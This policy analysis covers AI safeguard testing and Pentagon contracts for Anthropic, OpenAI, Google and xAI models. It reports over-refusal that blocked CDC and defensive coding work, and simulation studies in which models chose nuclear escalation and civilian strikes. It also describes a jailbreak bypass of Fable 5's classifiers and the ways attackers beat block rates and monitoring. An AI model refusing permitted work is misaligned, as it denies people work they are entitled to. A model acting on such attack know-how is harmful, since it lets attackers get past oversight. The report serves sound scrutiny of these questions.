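The bypass was still awkward for Anthropic, since thousands of hours of testing had missed something that Amazon found in two days. One likely reason is that Anthropic had directed its outside testers to tasks it particularly wanted to block, such as writing ransomware. People looking for a serious jailbreak may not report a minor one, or even notice it.

It was also unclear what counted as a failure. The launch card said that the safeguards would block hacking work useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic published a detailed list of what the classifiers should stop only after the models returned. That list treats finding flaws that other models can already find as low-risk work, and the classifiers block a large share of it only as a safety margin. An official reading the card in June could reasonably have called the bypass a failure, while Anthropic called it a borderline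 case. A buyer should ask for such a list before testing starts.

### The repair and its block rate

Anthropic trained a new classifier to stop the reported technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the classifier's success rate as 99.9%. Anthropic's own post and Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) give it as "over 99%". The difference matters because a 99% block rate lets through ten times as many attempts as a 99.9% rate.

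CAISI tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. An unnamed official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had judged an earlier round of changes not good enough. Both reports could be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still leave one gap that an agency wants closed. CAISI's own results would show how to reconcile them, but the public has only these secondhand accounts.

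If a safeguard has a 99.9% chance of blocking each attempt, regardless of the outcomes of other attempts, its chance of blocking all of 1,000 attempts is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore about 63%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at a 99.9% block rate | At a 99% block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% |

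The same arithmetic applies to a test in which every attack fails. If Fable 5's safeguards had let through one attempt in 1,000, there would still have been about a 14% chance that all 2,000 submissions in the private contest failed. A clean record of that length is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a safeguard is perfect.

Real attempts are not independent, so the true risk may be higher or lower than the table shows. Attackers learn from their failures. AISI's testers first succeeded with single questions and built on that to get through several steps of an attack, so their later attempts were more likely to succeed than their first. Once an attack works, its inventor can reuse or share it, and the next success may take almost no effort.

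However, someone who sends the same blocked prompt 1,000 times will probably get nearly the same result every time. Monitoring can also limit the number of attempts. If Anthropic closes an account after ten suspicious attempts, an attacker facing a 99.9% block rate has about a 1% chance of success, instead of 63% over 1,000 attempts, at least until the attacker opens another account.

The method of attack can matter more than the number of attempts. The public contestants, who couldn't rewind, found two jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts. The automated attacker was able to rewind and completed 5% of its tasks. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the tasks and models differed. Still, a block rate means little unless the developer also says who was attacking and with what tools.

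The figure for the new classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not techniques invented later. Also, not every failure helps an attacker. Anthropic said that in the few cases where the technique still worked, the model might give information too vague to be useful in an attack. That may well be true, but readers can't check it because Anthropic has not published the failures.

### The cost of false alarms

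A classifier can block 100% of attacks by blocking everything, so a block rate is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests the classifier blocks by mistake.

When attackers are rare, even a very good classifier with a low false-alarm rate can block far more legitimate users than attackers. Suppose a million people each send a model one request, 100 of them are attackers, and the classifier stops 99% of the attackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else. It would block 99 attackers and 9,999 legitimate users, so about 99% of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. If the developer cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the classifier would still block about ten legitimate users for every attacker.

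Moussouris had written that the problem Amazon found "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique. But she was right that the attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a government team that bought Fable 5 to repair its own software would have found it less useful after the change.

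False alarms also hinder outside checks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On one programming test, it sent every task to Opus 4.8. An agency that tried Fable 5 on its own work could likewise end up measuring the older model part of the time.

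In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It presumably thought that most of those blocks had been stopping harmless work. The September system card for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had produced at launch. These changes may be improvements, but after each one, a test of the earlier safeguards no longer describes the product on sale.

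### What a developer should have to show

Total testing hours are a poor measure of attack effort. A buyer needs to know how long skilled people, with automation and the ability to rewind, took to get past the safeguards on the exact product for sale, and how far they got. For Fable 5, the closest evidence is from AISI's few days of testing the final safeguards, a window AISI called compressed. A developer confident in its safeguards could give such testers several weeks before launch and publish what they achieved.

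The breadth of a jailbreak matters as much as the effort behind it, and the June dispute went on partly because the two sides had no shared way to describe breadth. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 without further scoring, and Anthropic would probably give Amazon's finding that level.

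That rule is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it has a weakness as a safety standard. The existing tools include other companies' models, and as those models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score even though an attacker could do just as much harm with it. If every developer measures its failures against its rivals' models, they could all report only minor jailbreaks while attackers become far more capable.

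The scale has already changed how Anthropic words its claims. In September Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest level, so the statement does not rule out serious jailbreaks just below it. It also differs from a claim of "no universal jailbreak", because a jailbreak could work on many tasks and still fall short of Critical if other models could already do those tasks.

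Monitoring is supposed to catch the attacks that get through. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse, and says this policy has hurt it with customers. It has not said how often its monitoring catches a successful jailbreak, or how quickly. Amazon told Anthropic about the June bypass, and there is no public sign that Anthropic had already noticed it. Monitoring may be weaker still for some government customers, since Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that it has limited visibility into how governments use its models.

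The repair took less than three weeks, part of which Anthropic spent waiting for several agencies to approve it. Nobody could misuse Fable 5 in the meantime because it was switched off. A buyer would learn more from knowing how long a dangerous jailbreak stays usable while a model is on sale. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It has not set a deadline for fully repairing such jailbreaks.

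## Comparing what the government receives with what was assessed

The tests of Fable 5's safeguards apply to the version sold to the public, which may not suit a government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude. The model refused some of the agency's prompts, and these refusals, which were meant for the public, interfered with its work. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon.

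A government can therefore have good reasons to want a version that refuses less. But once the developer changes the model, the system card may no longer describe what the government has bought.

### What each change does to the evidence

| Change for the government | Published capability tests | Published safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|
| A different checkpoint | May be too high or too low | Need repeating, because refusals can differ too |
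| Further training | Reassuring results may no longer hold | Need repeating, because training can weaken refusals that nobody meant to change |
| Fewer refusals | Mostly still apply | No longer apply to the requests concerned |
| Filters removed | Still apply | No longer apply where the filters did the work |
| Other tools attached | May understate what the model can do | May miss harm done through the new tools |
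| A network the developer cannot monitor | Still apply | No longer apply where they assume the developer will spot misuse |

Developers run many capability tests on a helpful-only version, so the results may apply better to a government model with few safeguards than to the product on general sale. The safeguard tests no longer apply to such a government model. For example, the attacks on Fable 5's filters do not help predict how Mythos 5 behaves without those filters.

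Further training is harder to allow for because it changes the model's weights. A model trained to work with intelligence reports may also become less cautious about other things, and the only way to find out is to test it again. A model with tools to run programs or search a database can do more damage than one that only answers questions, so a "below the threshold" finding from tests with poor tools should not reassure an agency that plans to supply good ones.

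Losing the filters may matter less on a classified network, because they exist largely to stop anonymous criminals, and everyone on the network should have a security clearance and a supervisor. But a clearance doesn't prevent mistakes by the model or a careless user, and it is little help if the organisation itself wants to misuse the model. System cards mostly don't report tests for misuse by the organisation.

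### Claude Gov

The best-documented government version is Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for US national security customers. The Pentagon has used it since March 2025. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at languages and dialects that matter to national security. It also wrote that they "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models, but gave no results.

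A model changed to refuse less should score differently from the original on at least some refusal tests, even if the tests are the same, and a buyer would want to know which scores changed and by how much. None of the four companies with Pentagon contracts appears to have published safety results for a version built for classified work. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of what an intelligence agency's model will and won't do could help an enemy. But Anthropic could probably publish Claude Gov's scores on some of the standard tests in its system cards without revealing much.

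More detail came out in court. The commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes block it, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has much less of the second layer. A program gives each prompt a risk score, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the ban and cannot directly see what the department does with the model.

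Anthropic also cannot alter Claude Gov or shut it down once it is in place. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the appeals court in Washington the same thing in April. To update the model, Anthropic has to supply a whole new one.

Most of these facts come from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and they helped Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had justified blacklisting the company partly by warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which Anthropic could not do without access. Ramasamy's account is still probably accurate, because the Pentagon had a strong reason to contradict him and the knowledge to do so, yet submitted no evidence that he was wrong. By the end, it was arguing only that a future version might arrive already sabotaged.

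The same facts cast doubt on Anthropic's ability to enforce its own rules, since a company that can't interfere with a model can't see anyone misusing it either. The Intercept notes that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

A model that doesn't change helps the buyer because its test results stay valid until the next model replaces it. According to Ramasamy, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. This is a much better answer than the department gave in 2025, when it would not say how it had vetted its suppliers' models. It means that someone outside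 the company has tested the version the government receives, although the public has not seen the results.

### The paper that asked for "minimal refusal rates"

What OpenAI supplies is less clear, even though many of its contract papers have been released. In September 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* revealed a version of the company's contract labelled P00003, which was among more than 400 pages The Intercept had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. This version required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document, signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to a version labelled P00003.

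OpenAI denies that the version it signed contained that definition. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said the paper looked like an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it.

The government changed its answer several times. When The Intercept asked whether the paper was the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested the paper might be a draft, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but could not say when. Finally, a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase was not in "any active"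 contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the released papers is marked as a draft, which supports the lawyer's first answer. But government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the signed contract could disprove it. The Pentagon's final statement is weaker than OpenAI's, because a contract is also no longer active once a later version replaces it. Until the department releases the signed text, OpenAI's account is plausible but unproven. Even if that account is true, the Pentagon asked for such a model.

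The public doesn't know what OpenAI agreed to deliver instead. Its agreement of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. The government also blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section, which might explain who watches the model in use. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may include one.

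OpenAI had been openly offering "custom models for national security" since June 2025, so a special version would not be scandalous in itself. The concern is which requests the model stops refusing, and the phrase "minimal refusal rates" does not specify them. Heidy Khlaaf thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that the model should very rarely refuse requests by mistake, which any customer would want.

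Two models can have exactly the same refusal rate but refuse different kinds of requests. Suppose officers send a model 1,000 requests, of which 980 are routine and 20 ask it to rank people as targets for an air strike. One model refuses only the 20 targeting requests. Another helps with all 20 but mistakenly refuses 20 routine ones. Both refuse 2% of requests, though the first is far more cautious about helping to kill people. A contract that sets a refusal rate should therefore set a separate one for each kind of request.

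### What Google and xAI changed

Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted the "any lawful use" clause for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for everyday work. He also reported that OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its normal guardrails, while Google and xAI removed some restrictions at the level of the model. The article doesn't specify which restrictions, and neither Google nor xAI responded to his questions. If the report is right, OpenAI's published safeguard tests would describe the portal's ChatGPT fairly well, while Google's and xAI's might not describe their products there.

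Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI signed a deal in February to put Grok on classified systems, again for all lawful use. Google followed in April. According to The Information, whose report CGTN (2026) summarised, Google agreed to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, a difference that Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also noted.

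Google's promise means that results from testing Gemini's filters in May may no longer hold in June. But an agency needs some way to get a filter fixed if it keeps blocking legitimate work. The arrangement would be much easier to defend if Google had to record each change and repeat the relevant tests, but it is not publicly known whether the contract requires this.

The reported contract also states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Lawyers usually write "shall not" to forbid something. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Google answered that it remained committed to the consensus against such uses. Based on the public wording,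 Turner is probably right that the limits would be hard to enforce.

### The "any lawful use" clause and the January memo

These deals follow an AI strategy memo that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The clause lets the department use a model for anything the law permits and bars the company from adding its own prohibitions.

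The department has a serious argument for the clause. Congress makes the law, and officials answer to Congress and the courts for how they follow it, while the companies are unelected. A commander also can't easily plan an operation around a tool whose supplier might object halfway through. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department.

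The clause covers any lawful use, including uses for which nobody has tested the model. It also doesn't make clear what should happen to refusals. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Read narrowly, this refers only to restrictions in contracts, but Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the words could reasonably cover technical safeguards too. She points to a draft clause for civilian agencies that would stop AI systems from refusing work on the basis of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

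Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, supported the narrow reading in a LinkedIn post quoted in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026). She wrote that the department had not asked OpenAI to change how its models behave, and had told it to "refuse whatever requests you want". This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that it had turned down a department draft calling for minimal refusals. Mulligan may have been thinking only of the talks over classified networks, but the draft is still good evidence that somebody in the department wanted changes to the model as well as to the contract.

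The memo also affects how much testing a government version is likely to get. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". He listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Speed has some benefit, because a year-old model may well be less reliable than its successor. But if a supplier has to adapt each new model for government use, the supplier and the department have 30 days to both adapt and test it. AISI had not finished testing even the commercial Fable 5 when it went on sale.

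### OpenAI's limits in the contract's own words

OpenAI signed its classified-network agreement on the day that Hegseth moved to blacklist Anthropic, which had refused to sign without its own limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announces three "red lines" and includes some of the contract's text, so readers can compare the two.

| Limit as OpenAI announced it | Limit in the published contract text | What the contract text may still allow |
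|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; since March, no intentional "domestic surveillance" | Monitoring within legal constraints, or by accident |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Directing weapons for which no rule requires human control |
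| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over high-stakes decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | Decisions for which those authorities don't require human approval |

The contract mostly ties OpenAI's announced limits to rules that the government writes or interprets, although the limits sound absolute. If the Pentagon adopted a policy allowing a weapon to choose its targets without a person, the published sentence about weapons would no longer forbid OpenAI's models from directing that weapon, unless a law or regulation still prohibited it.

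OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The sentence that restricts autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the text names the surveillance laws without specifying a version. The unpublished parts of the contract may clarify this. Tillipman points out that nobody can judge how tying the limits to current laws and policies would work without seeing those parts.

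Many of OpenAI's employees and users objected to the deal. Sam Altman admitted that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on 2 March he announced an amendment that he had asked Emil Michael to negotiate. Under the new text, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban covers "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from commercial sources.

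The reference to bought data was an improvement. The original text mentioned only "private information", which Axios explained could have left out the location records, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers sell. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reports that Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, had said the agreement already ruled out analysing such data in bulk. He may have been describing what both sides intended, but the published text had not made that ban clear.

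"Intentionally" and "deliberate" are harder to assess. Suppose an analyst gives the model purchased phone-location records and asks who has met a foreign arms dealer. The model lists 40 people, 25 of them Americans. The department could say that it was investigating a foreigner and came across the Americans by accident, although anyone could have predicted that the list would include some. Tech Policy Press raised the same question about what investigators collect incidentally from large datasets. Banning the model from producing any information about Americans would make it useless for much legitimate intelligence work, so some qualifier like these is probably necessary. Tillipman proposes either defining "domestic surveillance" to include foreseeable results like this list or setting rules for handling them.

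She also finds the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", ambiguous. They could reinforce the ban by restating the department's legal duties, or limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. Under the second interpretation, the amendment would add very little. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, said that every bad intelligence scandal of the past 30 years had a legal memo declaring the programme lawful.

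OpenAI also announced that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. That excludes the most obvious users for surveillance, but the two published sentences of the amendment don't mention the agencies. The Intercept (2026) said OpenAI's explanations that week had only raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

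### Whether OpenAI could enforce its limits

OpenAI has safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud, on its own systems, and has not given the department versions with "guardrails off". It can update its classifiers and use them to check that nobody crosses the red lines. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and its safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke it.

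According to this description, OpenAI can do things that Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. Anthropic's bans were clearer, but it could not see or block breaches. OpenAI, which was promoting its own deal, argued at the time that other developers had cut back their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Facts that later emerged in Anthropic's lawsuit largely support this.

OpenAI was confident that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because such weapons would need a model on board and OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud. This argument is persuasive for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but less so for the steps before an attack. Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that much of the identifying and tracking of targets happens in the cloud. Mass surveillance needs so much data that it could hardly happen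 anywhere else, so the cloud-only rule does nothing to prevent it.

The classifiers are the most promising safeguard, because they could stop a forbidden use before it happens. Mulligan called such technical controls "often more reliable than contract clauses". But a classifier usually has access only to the request and the data, not to the legal authority behind them. A request to list everyone who visited a certain address looks much the same whether or not the analyst has a warrant. Classifiers should therefore work better against obvious abuses, such as an order to rank a city's residents by political loyalty, than against the disputed cases that the contract's qualifiers create.

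The published text also doesn't settle what happens if a classifier blocks something that the law allows. The company can cite its "full discretion" over its safety systems, and the department the clause permitting "all lawful purposes". Tillipman asks which would prevail, and suspects from the January memo that the department would expect to prevail. Altman didn't sound certain either when he told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

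The cleared staff might notice abuses that a classifier misses. According to the February contract papers, OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. But the papers describe their job as helping the government use the system, which is different from policing it. Secrecy rules might also prevent an engineer who saw something worrying from telling anyone at OpenAI who lacks a clearance. Altman has told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

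OpenAI's right to end the contract is also a weak protection, because the company would exercise it only after the forbidden use had happened. The government might also refuse to stop using the model. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep Claude if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

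OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper, if its safety systems work as the company describes. Almost all the evidence that they do comes from OpenAI, and the section on oversight that might support the company's account is blacked out.

### What a buyer or legislator should ask

The customer first needs to know which version it is getting. The developer should identify the exact checkpoint, list every difference from the model in the system card, and promise to give notice of any change. An agency that doesn't hold the weights can ask the cloud provider hosting them for a cryptographic hash, which would show whether the developer had swapped the model after the tests.

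It should then ask who tested that version and on what tasks. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth in March whether the department had tested and evaluated Grok at all. She cited Wall Street Journal reports that a classified NSA review had found security concerns particular to Grok. People who had examined it in government settings also reportedly found it unusually easy to corrupt with manipulated data. These accounts are secondhand, but a buyer should hear about such weaknesses before signing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to have AI systems thoroughly checked before the government awards a contract.

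A buyer who asks about safeguards should get a list of the active filters, the refusal rate for each kind of request, and the names of the people who can change either. If the government can order changes, as it reportedly can with Google, someone should record them and decide which tests to repeat.

The answer to the question about monitoring should name a specific office. For example, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California established that Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores, but did not identify anyone who does. The scores protect no one unless someone reads them. That person should work outside the unit that uses the model, perhaps for an inspector general, and should have the clearance to see the prompts as well as the scores.

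Finally, a legislator should ask who can suspend the model, how quickly, and whether it stays off while the developer and the government argue about whether a use was lawful. If the developer had this power, the Pentagon would again fear losing a tool in the middle of an operation. It might be better to give the power to a government official outside the chain of command for that operation, and to agree in advance on the events that would require suspension. The developer could keep a right to withdraw after a fixed notice period long enough for the department to bring in another model.

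## When the developer says a model is unfit for a military use

In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude to run weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, or to carry out mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not good enough for the first use and should not be used for the second. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. It then blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have so far struck down one designation and upheld the other.

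Anthropic's warning is easier to believe than most developers' claims because it went against the company's commercial interest. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had threatened Anthropic with full blacklisting two days before its final refusal, and the company told the court that this could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Refusing may have won Anthropic some admirers, but few companies would risk so much revenue for publicity. Anthropic was probably sincere, though it could still have been wrong about Claude.

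### Two limits with different reasons

Anthropic denied that its limits were ideological. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

Testing could settle only the claim about weapons. If a later Claude model misidentified fewer people than trained soldiers do in realistic trials, Anthropic's objection to using it in weapons would be much weaker. No test result would resolve the objection to surveillance, because a model that made no mistakes would only make mass surveillance more effective.

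Anthropic mixed the two kinds of reason. One of its worries, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Testers could measure how often that happens. But the company's main point was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Constantin (2026) explains in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that Dario Amodei refused the phrase "all lawful uses" because US law permits some domestic surveillance. A promise to obey the law would not have met his objection.

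The weapons limit was also partly about values, since Anthropic said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values". However, in his public statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable. That suggests the company would have lifted the limit for a good enough model, but it did not publicly name a test result that would have sufficed. A customer facing such a refusal should ask for one, because a developer that can't name any result that would change its mind is probably not objecting because of reliability.

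### Evidence from simulated conflicts

Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer knows a great deal about how its model fails, but the court's account of the emails contains no error rate for Claude in choosing targets, and Anthropic's system cards include no test that measures one. The public has had to rely on outside researchers, who mostly study simulated conflicts.

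Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another. On each turn, they chose from moves ranging from concessions to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though full strategic attacks were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to give in or withdraw.

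This is alarming, but it is very weak evidence about how a model would behave in a weapon. Nobody proposes to let Claude decide whether to start a nuclear war, and the models may have been readier to use nuclear weapons because they were playing a game. Payne also didn't compare the models with human players in the same games. His most useful result for judging reliability is that GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline. A tester who had tried only the open-ended version would have badly misjudged how the model behaves under time pressure, which is common in war.

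Toby Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) deals more directly with targeting. He ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose what to attack, turn by turn. All three chose some civilian targets, in breach of the rule that armed forces must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models also accepted more civilian casualties in later turns.

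Drinkall's three models did not include Claude, and all were well behind the best models by the end of 2026. They were ordinary commercial models, whereas an army would presumably give a model detailed rules of engagement and test whether it followed them. Llama and Gemini differed almost fourfold, which suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal, so a result for one shouldn't be applied to another.

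Neither study tests the hardest part of the job, which is recognising a target from poor sensor data while an enemy tries to deceive the system. Older automatic weapons, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles, avoid much of this difficulty by attacking a narrow class of objects in a limited area. A general-purpose model would be most attractive in more varied situations, where its mistakes would be harder to predict.

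Amodei was probably right about the models of early 2026. The direct evidence is thin, but the studies found serious errors in much simpler settings, and nobody has published evidence that a language model can safely choose targets alone. For weapons, it is reasonable to treat a model as unfit until someone shows otherwise. That judgement could soon be out of date as models improve, which is a reason to repeat the tests instead of continuing to argue about the February statement.

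### The Pentagon's case for having the last word

The department mainly argued that the government decides which lawful military uses are acceptable, and that a supplier can't reserve part of that decision for itself. This argument did not depend on showing that Claude was reliable. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

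Restricting a model can be dangerous. If a model that helps coordinate air defences refuses a request during an attack, people may die. Judge Gregory Katsas took this risk seriously in the appeals court, writing of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", Reuters reported. A developer that considers only the harm its model might cause by acting will miss this risk.

But refusals that come from a model's training create a risk that contract terms don't, because they can stop the model in the middle of an operation. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. The best-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov.

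Accepting or deleting Anthropic's two contract terms would not have changed how Claude was trained or made it more likely to refuse requests. The department needed to test Claude to find out how often it refused legitimate military requests, just as it would need to test Claude's reliability as a weapon.

Some of the arguments in the Pentagon's favour also support Anthropic's claim. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They were discussing whether the government could trust Claude to follow instructions. If Claude is too unpredictable for that, it is also too unpredictable to choose whom to kill without supervision.

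Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, said in September that the department needed software for all lawful purposes "in an unconstrained way". According to Constantin, Michael suggested that the free market and talks with industry could deal with any harms. Market pressure may make chatbots more reliable, but it is a weaker safeguard for weapons, because the people a weapon kills by mistake are not its customers. The department's stronger argument is that officials answer to Congress and the courts, which is a good reason for the government to make the final decision about use. But officials should still consider the developer's knowledge of how the model fails as part of the evidence.

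### From the first talks to the blacklisting

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Until then, the department had not treated those two restrictions as a security problem, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

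Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December to 4 March. The emails, which became public during the lawsuit, were mostly polite. Amodei wrote that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations, and he offered more than once to help it switch to another supplier.

A meeting on 4 December caused lasting trouble. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said there that the department would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a limit. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond its usage policy. She may be right about what Anthropic intended, but an exception that depends on a phone call would be useless against an incoming missile,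 so Michael had reason to object.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the month after his "any lawful use" memo. According to Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses or be designated a supply-chain risk. He warned that the government might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

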